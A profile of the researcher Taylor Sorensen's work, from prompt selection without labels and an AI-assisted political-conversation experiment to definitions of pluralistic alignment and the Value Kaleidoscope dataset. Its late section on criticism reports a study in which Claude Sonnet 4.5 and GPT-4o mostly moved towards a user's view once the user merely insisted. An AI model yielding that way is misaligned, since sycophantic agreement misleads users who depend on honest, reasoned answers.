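# Taylor Sorensen: from language-model research at Brigham Young University to pluralistic alignment

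## Career and early work at Brigham Young University

Taylor Sorensen is an American computer scientist who works on making AI systems serve people with different values. Researchers cite him chiefly for the three definitions of a pluralistic AI system that he, Moore and colleagues set out in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). In his doctoral dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025), he counts the phrase "pluralistic alignment" among that paper's contributions but acknowledges that others had started on the problem before him.

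Nearly all of this work concerns large language models (LLMs), programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). An LLM assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. It writes by repeatedly drawing a token according to these probabilities and adding it to the text. A model with only this training is called a pretrained model. It may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, because people also write lists of questions. An instruction-tuned model is trained further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer.

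Much of that further training relies on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a second model learns to predict their picks as a score. Training then adjusts the LLM so that its answers score higher. RLHF is a standard tool of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. Sorensen objects that it maximises an average. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer a blunt reply to a question about a failing business and 40 prefer a gentle one. A single score per reply cannot show that the raters were split, and training on it pushes the model towards giving everyone the blunt reply. Sorensen allows that treating human values as uniform was a useful simplification for getting research started, but he thinks it is wrong.

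Sorensen received his bachelor's degree in applied and computational mathematics from Brigham Young University (BYU) in Provo, Utah, in April 2021. A year earlier he had joined the lab of David Wingate, a BYU computer scientist whose deep learning class, he writes, made him "fall in love with the magic of machine learning". He worked in the lab until September 2022, when he began a PhD at the University of Washington under Yejin Choi. He was an intern at the Allen Institute for AI in the summer of 2023 and a student researcher at Google DeepMind in the second half of 2024. By October 2025 he was a visitor at Stanford, according to the title slide of his guest lecture there, *Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). According to his CV, he joined the startup humans& in November 2025 and received his doctorate in December.

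Sorensen's first papers on language models were mostly about how to get a pretrained model to do a given task at all, a more basic problem than pluralism, which he took up later.

### Choosing a prompt without an answer key

Users who wanted GPT-3, the model OpenAI released in 2020, to judge film reviews had to place each review inside text that made the verdict a likely continuation. The surrounding text is called a template, and the template with a review inserted is called a prompt. Two templates that mean the same thing to a person can produce quite different accuracy, and so can a change in capitalization. People usually chose a template by testing each one on examples that someone had already labeled with the correct answers. Another method was to tune the prompt mathematically, but this required access to the model's internal weights, which OpenAI did not publish for GPT-3.

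*An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (Sorensen, Robinson et al., 2022) introduced a method for choosing prompt templates without labeled examples or access to the model's parameters. Sorensen shares first authorship with Joshua Robinson and Christopher Rytting, fellow students in David Wingate's laboratory. Wingate and Nancy Fulda, both of the computer science department, are the last two authors.

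The user writes a set of candidate templates, fills each with the same unlabelled inputs and reads off the model's probabilities for the next token. Tokens that begin the same answer ("Yes", "yes", " YES") go into one pile, tokens that begin no permitted answer drop out, and what remains, rescaled to sum to one, is a probability for each answer. The user then computes the mutual information between the inputs X and the model's answers Y, and keeps the template with the highest value:

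$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$$

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. With two possible answers, it ranges from 0 bits (all the probability on one answer) to 1 bit (an even split). H(Y) is the entropy of the model's probabilities averaged over all the inputs, and it is high when the model does not lean towards one answer overall. H(Y|X) is the average of the entropies for each input, and it is low when the model usually puts most of the probability on one answer. The difference, H(Y) − H(Y|X), is therefore large for a template under which the model puts most of the probability on one answer for each input and that answer varies between inputs.

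In an invented example, the task is to say whether a review is positive, and half of the reviews are. Under template A, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on positive reviews and 0.1 on negative ones. Averaged over all reviews, its prediction is an even split, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Each review has a 0.9/0.1 split, whose entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.53 bits. Under template B, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for every review. It is just as confident, but H(Y) and the entropy for each review are both about 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.

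| Template | "Yes" on positive reviews | "Yes" on negative reviews | Entropy of the average | Average entropy per review | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Template D scores exactly as high as A, even though it consistently swaps the labels, so a user who takes the likelier answer gets every review wrong. The formula doesn't use the correct labels, so it can't detect the swap. A template that led the model to sort reviews by length would also score well, provided the model sorted them confidently and split them evenly between the labels.

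Sorensen and his colleagues used calibration to explain why high mutual information should go with high accuracy. A model is calibrated if the answers to which it gives 60% probability turn out right 60% of the time. Earlier research had found this property in large networks trained for about one pass over their data. They calculated that GPT-3 had made 1.57 passes on average. This evidence is suggestive at best, so the case for the method rests on whether it works. The average covers collections of text that GPT-3 saw different numbers of times, and a model that is calibrated on ordinary text may not be calibrated when given a clumsy prompt.

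To test the method, Sorensen and his co-authors wrote 20 templates by hand for each of eight standard datasets, with tasks ranging from guessing a missing word in a story to judging film reviews. They ran 500 examples from each dataset through eight models, the smallest with 124 million parameters and the largest, GPT-3, with 175 billion. On the largest model, the template the method chose beat the average template on every dataset and was the best of the 20 on three of them. Averaged over the datasets, its accuracy was 90% of the way from the average template's to the best template's. For example, if the average template scored 60% and the best 80%, the chosen one would score 78%. With only two unlabelled examples, the method already chose much better than chance. It also did better than choosing by accuracy on a handful of labelled examples, though choosing by accuracy often did better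 when there were more labelled examples.

Across the templates, the correlation between mutual information and accuracy on the largest model ranged from 0.92 on a reading task to 0.33 on WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. No template did much better than guessing on WiC, so there were hardly any good ones to find. With smaller models, some correlations on two-answer tasks were negative, as low as −0.5, meaning that templates with more mutual information tended to be less accurate. Sorensen and colleagues warn that high mutual information does not guarantee accuracy, and advise against using the method on a task without some idea of how high a score is high enough. They suggest combining the answers from the top five templates in case the highest-scoring one is a fluke. On all but one dataset, this did at least as well as combining all 20, with a quarter of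 the computation.

Other groups proposed their own ways of picking prompts from a model's probabilities, and each tested its method on different data. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis*, put them side by side on 13 datasets, with 100 prompts for each. No method won everywhere. Mutual information stood out where some answers were commoner than others and came close behind the leaders where the answers were evenly balanced. It did worse where the options were whole sentences that changed with every question. The reason for that is mundane: the original version reads only the first token of each answer, which is plenty for "yes" or "no" and too little for a sentence. (The BYU group had noted that longer answers would be easy to handle, and kept to one token for simplicity and to save computation.)

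Yang and colleagues also found that the rival methods roughly correspond to parts of the mutual-information formula, though the match is poor for a couple of them. This let them combine parts of different methods. They scored each method by its chosen prompt's performance as a percentage of the best prompt's. The best existing method, which uses something close to H(Y) alone, scored 87.79%. A version of mutual information with features from two rivals scored 94.98%. The highest score, 96.85%, came from a simpler method that applies the original formula to all the tokens of an answer and corrects each answer's probability by dividing it by its average over the inputs. These percentages are not comparable with the 90% from 2022, which is a share of the gap between the average prompt and the best one, a harder scale.

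The repairs make no difference to template D, because swapping the two answers throughout doesn't change any quantity in the formula. One rival approach could in principle detect the swap by comparing each prompt's answers with the combined answers of all the prompts, but only if most of the prompts are right.

### Suggestions in the middle of an argument

The best-known result of the BYU collaboration outside computer science is a field experiment on political argument. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tested whether an LLM could improve conversations between political opponents without changing either side's views. Lisa Argyle, Ethan Busby and Joshua Gubler are political scientists at BYU, and Christopher Bail is a sociologist at Duke University. The eight authors contributed equally and are listed alphabetically, so Sorensen's place near the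 end doesn't indicate a smaller contribution. According to his CV, he engineered the technique for rephrasing messages with GPT-3.

In October 2022, 1,574 people took part in an experiment with a GPT-3 chat assistant. The researchers paired Americans who wanted stricter gun laws with Americans who thought the laws were about right or too strict, and randomly assigned each pair to chat with or without the assistant. In pairs with the assistant, only one person saw it. At every other turn, GPT-3 intercepted that person's message and offered three rewrites. One restated the partner's point to show understanding, one acknowledged that the partner could legitimately disagree, and one was more polite. The person could send any of the rewrites, edit them or keep the original. People accepted a rewrite about two-thirds of the time, and the rewrites changed the tone of messages without changing their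 topics.

Afterwards, everyone filled in a survey with two main scales. Conversation quality covered feelings such as being heard and understood by the partner. Democratic reciprocity, a term from political theory, covered willingness to grant opponents in general the same right to argue their case that one wants for oneself. The gains went mainly to the partners of people who used the assistant. When the assistant had intervened at least once, these partners rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in control chats did and scored 2.5 points higher on reciprocity. With all four interventions, the gain in reciprocity was about 6 points. The users did not report a better conversation, which makes sense because the rewrites flattered their partners and not them. Their reciprocity, however, rose nearly as much as their partners' did.

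The 6-point figure should be read with more caution than the others. Only 44% of participants were in chats that ran the planned length. The paper compares those chats with control chats of equal length, which is fair only if the assistant had no effect on who stayed to the end. It reports several checks in support of that assumption.

Participants' views on gun laws shifted a little on average over the conversations, but no more with GPT-3's help than without it. This was by design. Busby told Nautilus, a science magazine, "We wanted this to be about improving people's experiences with disagreement." When the researchers contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no sign that the assistant's benefits had persisted. The experiment is therefore evidence of a modest, temporary change in how people say they feel about an exchange and about their opponents, on one issue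 in one country. Argyle and colleagues point out that human-led programmes have effects of similar size but are much harder to run for millions of conversations.

A later study from outside the group had similar results. In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025) used an LLM to vary the tone, reasons and openness to compromise in political messages, then looked at how people in the United States and Britain replied. Together, the three elements made a high-quality reply roughly 1.6 to 2 times as likely. They too found no change in political attitudes.

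### Two smaller projects and what carried over

In *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction*, Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen (2022) trained a few artificial tokens to have the same effect on a model as a long prompt. They compressed about 900 tokens of offensive text into a single token and used it as a negative example to steer the model away from toxic language. The single token often worked better than the full text.

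In *Towards Coding Social Science Datasets with Language Models* (2023), Rytting, Sorensen and colleagues gave GPT-3 two or three worked examples and had it sort political texts into categories, work usually done by student assistants. On summaries of congressional hearings, GPT-3 matched the original labels 60% of the time, while three people the team had trained matched them 63%, 66% and 55% of the time.

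Some of what Sorensen later became known for already appears in these papers, most clearly in the coding study. He and his coauthors treated the hearings as having no real ground truth because their human coders disagreed so often, and they wrote that a model with the right conditioning "could emulate specific heterogeneous groups of coders". That is close to what he would later call steerable pluralism, a model's ability to reflect a particular group or perspective when asked. The gun-policy experiment started from lasting disagreement and was not meant to resolve it. The prompt-compression work was also about steering a model's output, though only towards politeness or the subject of one of the test prompts, cats.

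The mutual-information paper fits the pattern less well than it might seem to. Its method uses the model's whole probability distribution, and its abstract mentions aligning models, but only in the sense of getting them to perform a task. Its datasets have one correct answer per question, and the method favours prompts that lead the model to give one answer a high probability each time, which would be a fault on questions where reasonable people differ.

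In his dissertation acknowledgements, Sorensen thanks Wingate for the class, for a talk that interested him in graduate school, and for taking him on as a research assistant. He has not described the BYU years as the first stage of a plan. He names sixteen people whose work inspired him to study pluralism and alignment together, none of them from the BYU group, and writes that without Choi he would not have asked the questions he did. Rytting is the only BYU collaborator who later co-authored the 2024 paper on pluralistic alignment.

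## Three definitions of pluralism in AI

RLHF maximises an average preference, which is a single target for everyone. In his Stanford lecture of October 2025, Sorensen called the existence of such a target the "unstated assumption in most alignment work". He replied that people's values differ, quoting the political philosopher John Rawls on the "incompatible yet reasonable" doctrines of modern democracies. He also said that "Alignment should support pluralistic values". That recommendation doesn't follow from the claim that values differ, because a developer could accept that claim and still think that one careful compromise is the best a model can offer.

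Sorensen argues for the second claim in the Roadmap paper, written with Choi and ten others and published in July 2024 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Some of the paper's reasons are practical. Users can't customise a model that holds firmly to one set of values. A company that offers the same system to everybody needs to know how it performs for different people and purposes, and an average score hides this. Disagreement between raters is also information, and a model that keeps perspectives apart may make it easier to trace a decision to its source. Other reasons are moral. Many societies value the acceptance of competing views for its own sake, exposure to different ideas improves deliberation, and unfairness grows when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Someone who rejects the moral reasons can still accept the practical ones, but those support less. Wanting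 to customise a model, for instance, is no reason to make its answers match public opinion.

### Overton pluralism

In the paper, M is a model, x is a query and y is an answer. An invented example of a query is "My mother is 82 and has started to forget things. Where should she live?" Suppose 60% of a population would say she should live with her child, 30% would say she should stay in her own home with a paid carer, and 10% would say she should move to a care home.

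Sorensen and his co-authors call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from all backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. R is the set of query-answer pairs that pass the test for reasonableness, and the Overton window of a query is the set of its reasonable answers:

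$$W(x) = \{y \in \mathcal{Y} \mid (x, y) \in R\}$$

The name comes from political science, where the Overton window is the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model is Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x), meaning its response contains every reasonable answer and no others. For the query about the mother, such a model would present all three options in one reply.

The difficulty is who decides what is reasonable. The paper suggests surveying people, grouping similar answers and then polling again, with a minimum level of support for an answer to count. It doesn't set that minimum, though the care home would be in the window at 5% and out at 15%. The definition also allows extra restrictions from above, for example for safety, and whoever writes them then helps decide what is reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues admit that several of their definitions are hard to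 apply, but call this "a necessary difficulty" for measuring pluralism precisely. They say they are not trying to settle whom a model should be aligned to.

A related worry is false balance, in which a fringe claim gets the same space as a well-supported one. Read literally, the definition could lead to this, because a false belief would count as reasonable if enough people held it. The paper proposes stating how much support or certainty each answer has, but concedes that LLMs are bad at this.

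### Steerable pluralism

A steerable model takes a query *x* and an attribute *a* from a set *A* of perspectives that it should be able to reflect, such as values, schools of thought or groups of people. The model is steerably pluralistic with respect to *A* if its response *M*(*x*, *a*) is always consistent with *a* or follows from it. For example, if the user asks for advice that puts a parent's independence first, the model recommends a carer at home.

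Someone has to choose the attributes in A, and the paper accepts that developers may want to exclude some, such as hate speech. A model told to answer as an elderly Catholic may produce a caricature, since elderly Catholics disagree with one another. Sorensen and his co-authors warn of this "flattening" and recommend testing combinations of attributes as well as single ones. When a group is divided, they would apply something like an Overton window within it.

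*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 papers, makes the test stricter. If a model changes its answers when told about a group, that shows only that it reacts to the instruction. To show that it represents the group faithfully, researchers must check that its answers are closer to those of real members after the instruction than before. They should also include questions on which groups hardly differ, because a model that invents a difference there is stereotyping.

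### Distributional pluralism

Under the third definition, a model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population if it is as likely to give each answer to a query as that population is. Over 1,000 separate conversations about the mother, it would recommend moving her in about 600 times, a carer about 300 times and a care home about 100 times. Each user would hear only one of these recommendations, which makes the property odd for an adviser. It is better suited to research, such as testing a survey on simulated respondents before paying for real ones.

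Such a model repeats common views more often than rare ones, even when the common views are harmful. The paper proposes first filtering out answers that fall outside a window of reasonableness. If the most popular of three answers were abusive, the model would drop it and divide its replies between the other two. Someone still has to decide what counts as reasonable. It is also unclear which population a general assistant like ChatGPT should match, and for most open-ended questions nobody has measured how people answer.

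The choice of population also matters because a model can match a combined population while misrepresenting the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, in which 80% and 20% of people prefer option A. A model that reverses the two figures still matches the combined population, where 50% prefer A.

The three properties come apart easily, as three simple models of the mother's case show:

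| Model's behaviour | Overton | Steerable | Distributional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents all three options, whatever the user asks for | Yes | No | No |
| Gives the option that fits a requested value, otherwise always "move her in" | No | Yes | No |
| Draws one option at 60/30/10 and ignores requests | No | No | Yes |

Overton and distributional pluralism conflict, since one reply can't both contain every answer and be a single answer sampled from them. Sorensen and colleagues say that one model may be unable to satisfy all the definitions, and that not all of them are desirable in every setting. A customer-service system, for example, shouldn't vary its answers at random.

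### Three kinds of benchmark

The paper also defines three ways to build pluralism into a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. A multi-objective benchmark reports several scores, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, without merging them. One model clearly beats another only if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether a single model can shift between weightings of those scores on request. This assumes that values can be traded off, and the paper notes that many philosophers who believe in plural values deny this.

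A jury-pluralistic benchmark models each member of a chosen group separately and combines their ratings with an explicit rule. Suppose three jurors rate one reply 9, 9 and 1, and another 6, 6 and 6. The first reply wins if the rule averages the ratings (6.3 against 6), but the second wins if the rule counts only the lowest rating. The benchmark's designer has to choose a rule openly, though nothing in the benchmark determines which one is right. Estimating each juror's ratings may take a lot of data, and one juror's 6 may not mean the same as another's.

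### Evidence that alignment narrows a model's answers

The paper claims on empirical grounds that current alignment techniques can reduce distributional pluralism. The training objectives give a theoretical reason to expect this. Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to what people wrote, and the penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. RLHF instead pushes a model towards always giving the preferred answer, however narrow the preference. In the lecture, Sorensen described pretraining as "EXACTLY distributional learning" and said RLHF "encourages spiky distributions".

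Two earlier studies had suggested the same. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found that aligned models resembled the American public less than unaligned ones did, and Durmus and colleagues (2023) found that aligned models concentrated their probability on a few answers. Sorensen and colleagues then compared pretrained models with their tuned versions on 741 multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys and 120 items from a personality test. They showed each model a few worked examples so that it would answer with an option's letter, then recorded the probability it assigned to each letter. They repeated this with five prompts, randomly varying the answers in the examples, and averaged the results.

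To compare a model's probabilities P with people's answers Q, they used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far each lies from the midpoint between them, N = (P + Q)/2:

$$d(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}KL(P\|N) + \tfrac{1}{2}KL(Q\|N)}$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. The Jensen–Shannon distance is 0 when P and Q are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when they have no answer in common. On that scale, a model that always answered "move her in" would be 0.49 away from the 60/30/10 split. The paper doesn't state which base it uses, so its scores can be compared with each other but not necessarily with this 0.49.

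| Pretrained model → tuned version | US opinion | Japanese opinion | Personality test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA → Alpaca | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.40 → 0.45 | 0.22 → 0.32 |
| LLaMA → Tulu | 0.38 → 0.52 | 0.40 → 0.54 | 0.22 → 0.48 |
| Llama 2 7B → Chat | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.47 → 0.57 | 0.37 → 0.51 |
| Llama 2 13B → Chat | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.40 → 0.55 | 0.42 → 0.46 |
| Gemma 7B → instruction-tuned | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.33 → 0.51 | 0.29 → 0.56 |
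| GPT-3 (davinci-002) → GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.42 → 0.43 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

The tuned version matched people less closely than its base model in every comparison except GPT-3 on the personality test. The paper advises caution about the GPT-3 pair because it is unclear whether davinci-002 is the base of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Alpaca and Tulu were instruction-tuned without RLHF, so RLHF can't be the only cause of the weaker match.

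Much of the gap seems to come from how widely the models spread their probability. On the opinion questions, the average entropy of people's answers was just under 1. The pretrained models' answers were more spread out than people's (1.19 to 1.40), and those of all the tuned models except Alpaca were less so (0.51 to 0.81). The researchers also shuffled each model's probabilities among the options, which keeps the spread but removes any information about which answers are popular. On the US questions, this raised the distance by 0.14 for both Llama 2 13B (0.37 to 0.51) and its chat version (0.53 to 0.67), so the gap between them stayed at 0.16. This suggests that the chat version captured which answers Americans favour about as well as the pretrained one, and differed mainly by putting too much probability on its top choice.

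This finding covers models from 2024 and earlier answering multiple-choice questions, and its authors called for larger tests. Sorensen returned to the question in 2025 with a training method called Spectrum Tuning. The finding also has a more favourable reading. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake et al., 2024) looked at open-ended questions and found that aligned models gave less varied responses largely because they dropped unhelpful material and combined the content of several responses from the pretrained model into one longer reply. A model can't do that when it has to pick a letter, so both results can hold. Sorensen similarly said in his lecture that further training helps Overton pluralism "to the extent that people prefer it", has mixed effects on steerability and harms distributional pluralism.

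### An attempt to build all three

Shangbin Feng of the University of Washington led a team, including Sorensen, that tried to implement the definitions in one system (*Modular Pluralism*, 2024). The team trained six small "community" models on left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and social media, and had them comment on each query for a larger LLM. In Overton mode, the LLM summarises all the comments. In steerable mode, it picks the comment that best fits the requested attribute and bases its answer on that comment. In distributional mode, it produces a set of answer probabilities from each comment, and the system averages these sets, weighted by community size. The large model needs no retraining, so the method can work with commercial models whose weights are secret, as long as their answer probabilities are available.

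In tests on six LLMs, coverage of relevant values, which were taken from Sorensen's earlier dataset Value Kaleidoscope, rose by 68.5% on average. Steerability and the match to survey answers also improved. The gains in matching national opinion were largest for the United States (25.8%) and smallest for Nigeria (9.3%), as expected from mostly American training text. Adding a community model trained on African cultural norms reduced the distance from national opinion in Nigeria and Kenya by a further 6.7%. But the LLM's final replies reflected only about half of the community models' comments. *Modular Pluralism* also acknowledges that the method requires extra computation and that hateful groups might add their own model.

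Modular Pluralism did worse on medical questions. In *VITAL*, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) tested it on health dilemmas, using the same community models. For all eight aligned LLMs, instructing the model to be pluralistic covered more of the relevant values than Modular Pluralism did. With ChatGPT, the instruction covered 32% and Modular Pluralism 18%. The community models, trained on political news and Reddit, often failed to mention what mattered in a medical case, and the summary could not restore the views they left out. The method did relatively better at matching distributions. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the community models with one small model trained to give several perspectives itself.

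### Later use and criticism

The main advance on the Overton definition has been a way to measure it with people. For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which Sorensen co-authored, 1,208 Americans wrote their views on political and personal questions, voted on one another's statements and rated how well replies from eight LLMs represented their views. The researchers grouped participants by their votes and treated each group as one viewpoint in the Overton window. A reply covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating is at least 4 out of 5, and the score is the share of viewpoints covered. A reply about the mother that left out the care home would score 2/3, or 0.9 in a version that weights each viewpoint by its popularity.

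The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on average. The score was still only 0.69 when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models covered it. The study also compared pluralism with political neutrality and found that the more pluralistic models tended to seem more slanted. The evidence is weak, with seven models and a correlation of −0.41, but distinguishing pluralism from neutrality makes sense because a bland centrist reply can seem neutral to everyone while representing hardly anyone's views.

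Work on steering has applied the definition and shown a limit to it. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, have an LLM rate ready-made replies on attributes such as care, fairness and authority, then choose the one closest to the user's preferred profile. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, test whether a model can follow an organisation's policy. They inferred a policy from old German credit decisions and found that it gave sex and marital status about as much weight as length of employment. When told the policy, five LLMs moved only slightly towards it. By the definition, steering failed, but a model that followed the policy would have copied what may well be discrimination. The value of faithful steering therefore depends heavily on the choice of A.

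The distributional definition depends on knowing how often people give each answer. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* (2026) extends it to open-ended writing by collecting human responses and checking which parts of their range a model's outputs reach. Researchers have taken up the three definitions unevenly. Among studies that tested a definition against a specified human population, Wu and Bodhwani counted 16 uses of the steerable definition, 18 of the distributional and only 4 of the Overton. They argue that the definitions are incomplete because they don't specify whose preferences decide whether a model has succeeded. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* (2024) makes a related political argument that pluralistic methods in general can move beyond the developers' own values and still lack democratic legitimacy.

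In May 2026, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) raised a more basic objection in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*. They argue that all three definitions concern which views a model's responses contain, but people encounter the model in conversation. LLMs trained on human ratings tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with whoever they are talking to. If a model tells both supporters and opponents of care homes that they are right, its replies look diverse when pooled, but no user encounters a disagreement.

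They tested this with two-turn conversations in which the user made a contested claim and then insisted on it without offering a new argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73% of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o in 81% of 100. Coders judged that only 18% of Claude's revisions and 11% of GPT-4o's were based on a reason. The study is small, the researchers wrote the prompts themselves, and newer models have replaced both. The coders had to mark doubtful cases as giving in, so the true share of reasoned revisions may be higher than reported (the paper says the opposite, apparently by mistake).

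The paper's summary measure has a more serious problem. It scores a reply zero unless the reply marks the limits of the view it expresses, and only 11.6% of Claude's second replies did so. The average should therefore be at most 0.116, but the paper reports 0.21. Unless the calculation left out many conversations, one of these figures is wrong. The finding that the models usually gave way doesn't depend on this measure.

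How much this counts against the Roadmap depends on the definition. Overton pluralism rules out the behaviour, because W(x) contains every reasonable answer to the question, even if the user has said which one they prefer. The fault there lies with tests that leave out the user's opinion. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) included it when comparing LLM replies with the range of claims in real online discussions. Coverage fell when the model was given the user's opinion. The behaviour counts more against steerable pluralism. A user who says "I think a care home is best" may be asking for advice from that standpoint or just mentioning an opinion, and the definition gives no way to tell which.

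## Modelling the values of groups and individuals

A model can reflect a requested perspective only if the request describes it in a form the model can use. Sorensen worked on such descriptions in two projects, both described in one chapter of his dissertation. One, which came before the Roadmap paper, dealt with values in general, specifically which ones bear on a decision and which choice they favour. The other tried to infer a particular person's values from their past judgements.

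### Value Kaleidoscope

*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) starts from value pluralism, the view that there are several distinct values that do not all reduce to a single one, such as happiness. Pluralism differs from relativism, which holds that no moral system is more correct than another. The paper takes no firm position on either view. Sorensen began the project at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. His co-authors included Liwei Jiang, a fellow student in Choi's group, Sydney Levine, a cognitive scientist at the institute who studies moral judgement, and John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford.

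They sorted moral considerations into values, rights and duties. A value is a good or an ideal that people pursue, such as honesty. A right is a claim against other people or society, such as the right to education or the right not to be harmed. A duty is an obligation that holds whether or not one wants to fulfil it, and breaking it can justify blame. One entry in their dataset concerns a person who robs in order to eat. The value of survival and the robber's right to food count in favour of the robbery, while the victim's right to property and the robber's duty to respect other people's belongings count against it.

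The dataset, ValuePrism, covers 31,000 situations. They came from Delphi, an online demonstration by Jiang and others that gave moral verdicts on whatever users typed in. The team filtered 1.3 million of these queries and limited toxic or sexually explicit ones to about 5% of the final set. The dataset still reflects what users chose to type. Its largest cluster, with 732 situations, is about stealing bread for the hungry, and another 68 situations are about killing a bear.

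For each situation, GPT-4 listed the relevant values, rights and duties, explained each one briefly and labelled it as supporting the action, opposing it or possibly either. This produced 218,000 entries, about seven per situation, for just over $1,000. The researchers found their own lists more accurate, but GPT-4's usually covered more. Paying people to write that many entries would have cost too much.

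Crowdworkers then checked a tenth of the data, three to each entry. All three rated the entry good in 91% of cases and the label correct in 87%. Invited to add anything missing, they did so only 0.35% of the time. The researchers also looked for 41 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found all but one, protection from arbitrary interference with privacy. (That looks like a failure of the search, since other entries do mention a right to privacy.)

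### Whose values GPT-4 wrote down

The values a language model writes may be mostly those of the majority groups that dominate its training text. Sorensen and colleagues raise this objection and ran a second study to address it. They recruited 613 people in the United States, seeking out members of marginalised groups, and showed them 683 entries from 100 situations. Participants said whether they personally agreed with each entry and whether any of their own views were missing. They agreed 81% of the time. Agreement did not differ significantly by age, gender, race, politics, sexual orientation, religion, religiosity or education, once the researchers had corrected for the number of comparisons. The researchers present this result, along with the low rate of omissions in the first check, as evidence against a serious bias, and call for a more extensive study.

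The evidence is weaker than it sounds. People reported a missing perspective 30% of the time in the second study, compared with 0.35% in the first check. Part of this gap comes from the questions, because the first check asked whether an entry was reasonable for somebody to hold and the second asked about the participant's own views. Many participants also didn't say what was missing. The groups were often tiny, with only three Hindus and two Muslims in the breakdown by religion, so a large difference could have gone unnoticed. Some individual entries did divide people. For example, 11 of 14 liberals but none of the three conservatives agreed that giving rich people's land to the poor might lead to more efficient use of it.

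### What Kaleido does with a situation

The team used ValuePrism to train Kaleido, a family of open models with 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Kaleido can generate considerations that bear on a situation, such as honesty and the friend's well-being for "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings". Given a situation and one consideration, it estimates the probability that the consideration is relevant and the probabilities that it supports the action, opposes it or could do either. In this example, honesty opposes the lie, the friend's well-being supports it, and economic well-being is irrelevant. The model can also write a sentence explaining how the consideration relates to the situation.

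To produce a full list, the system generates 100 candidates, drops those with low relevance scores and removes near-duplicates. It can also add the considerations up into a verdict on an action *a*:

$$V(a) = \sum_{v} R(v \mid a) \times V(v \mid a)$$

R is the relevance of consideration *v*, and V(v | a) is its valence, or how far it supports or opposes the action. With invented numbers on a scale from −1 (opposes) to 1 (supports), honesty might have relevance 0.9 and valence −0.9, and the friend's well-being might have relevance 0.8 and valence 0.7. The sum of the products is −0.81 + 0.56 = −0.25, which is mildly against the lie. A user who doesn't want honesty to count can set its weight to zero, and the sum becomes 0.56, in favour of the lie. When some considerations supported an action and others opposed it, other datasets were more likely to have marked the situation as ambiguous or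 controversial, although nobody had trained Kaleido to predict this.

Crowdworkers compared Kaleido's lists with GPT-4's on 200 new situations. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that Kaleido won, where 50% would be a draw. GPT-4 listed 7.0 items on average.

| Version of Kaleido | Items listed | Overall preference | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 8.2 | 55.5 | 65.1 | 58.9 |
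| Same, set to longer lists | 11.1 | 58.0 | 86.1 | 69.0 |
| Same, set to shorter lists | 5.0 | 39.0 | 27.4 | 32.4 |
| 11 billion parameters | 8.3 | 58.3 | 71.1 | 62.5 |

The small model surprisingly beat the model whose output it learned from, partly because of the length of its lists. A shorter list of the most relevant items should have contained fewer mistakes, but the short version did badly even on accuracy, so raters seem to have rewarded length there too. Their agreement with one another on accuracy was also little better than chance. Filtering helped independently of length. Without the relevance filter, the system listed 11.2 items and won 51.9% of overall comparisons, against 58.0% for filtered lists of the same length.

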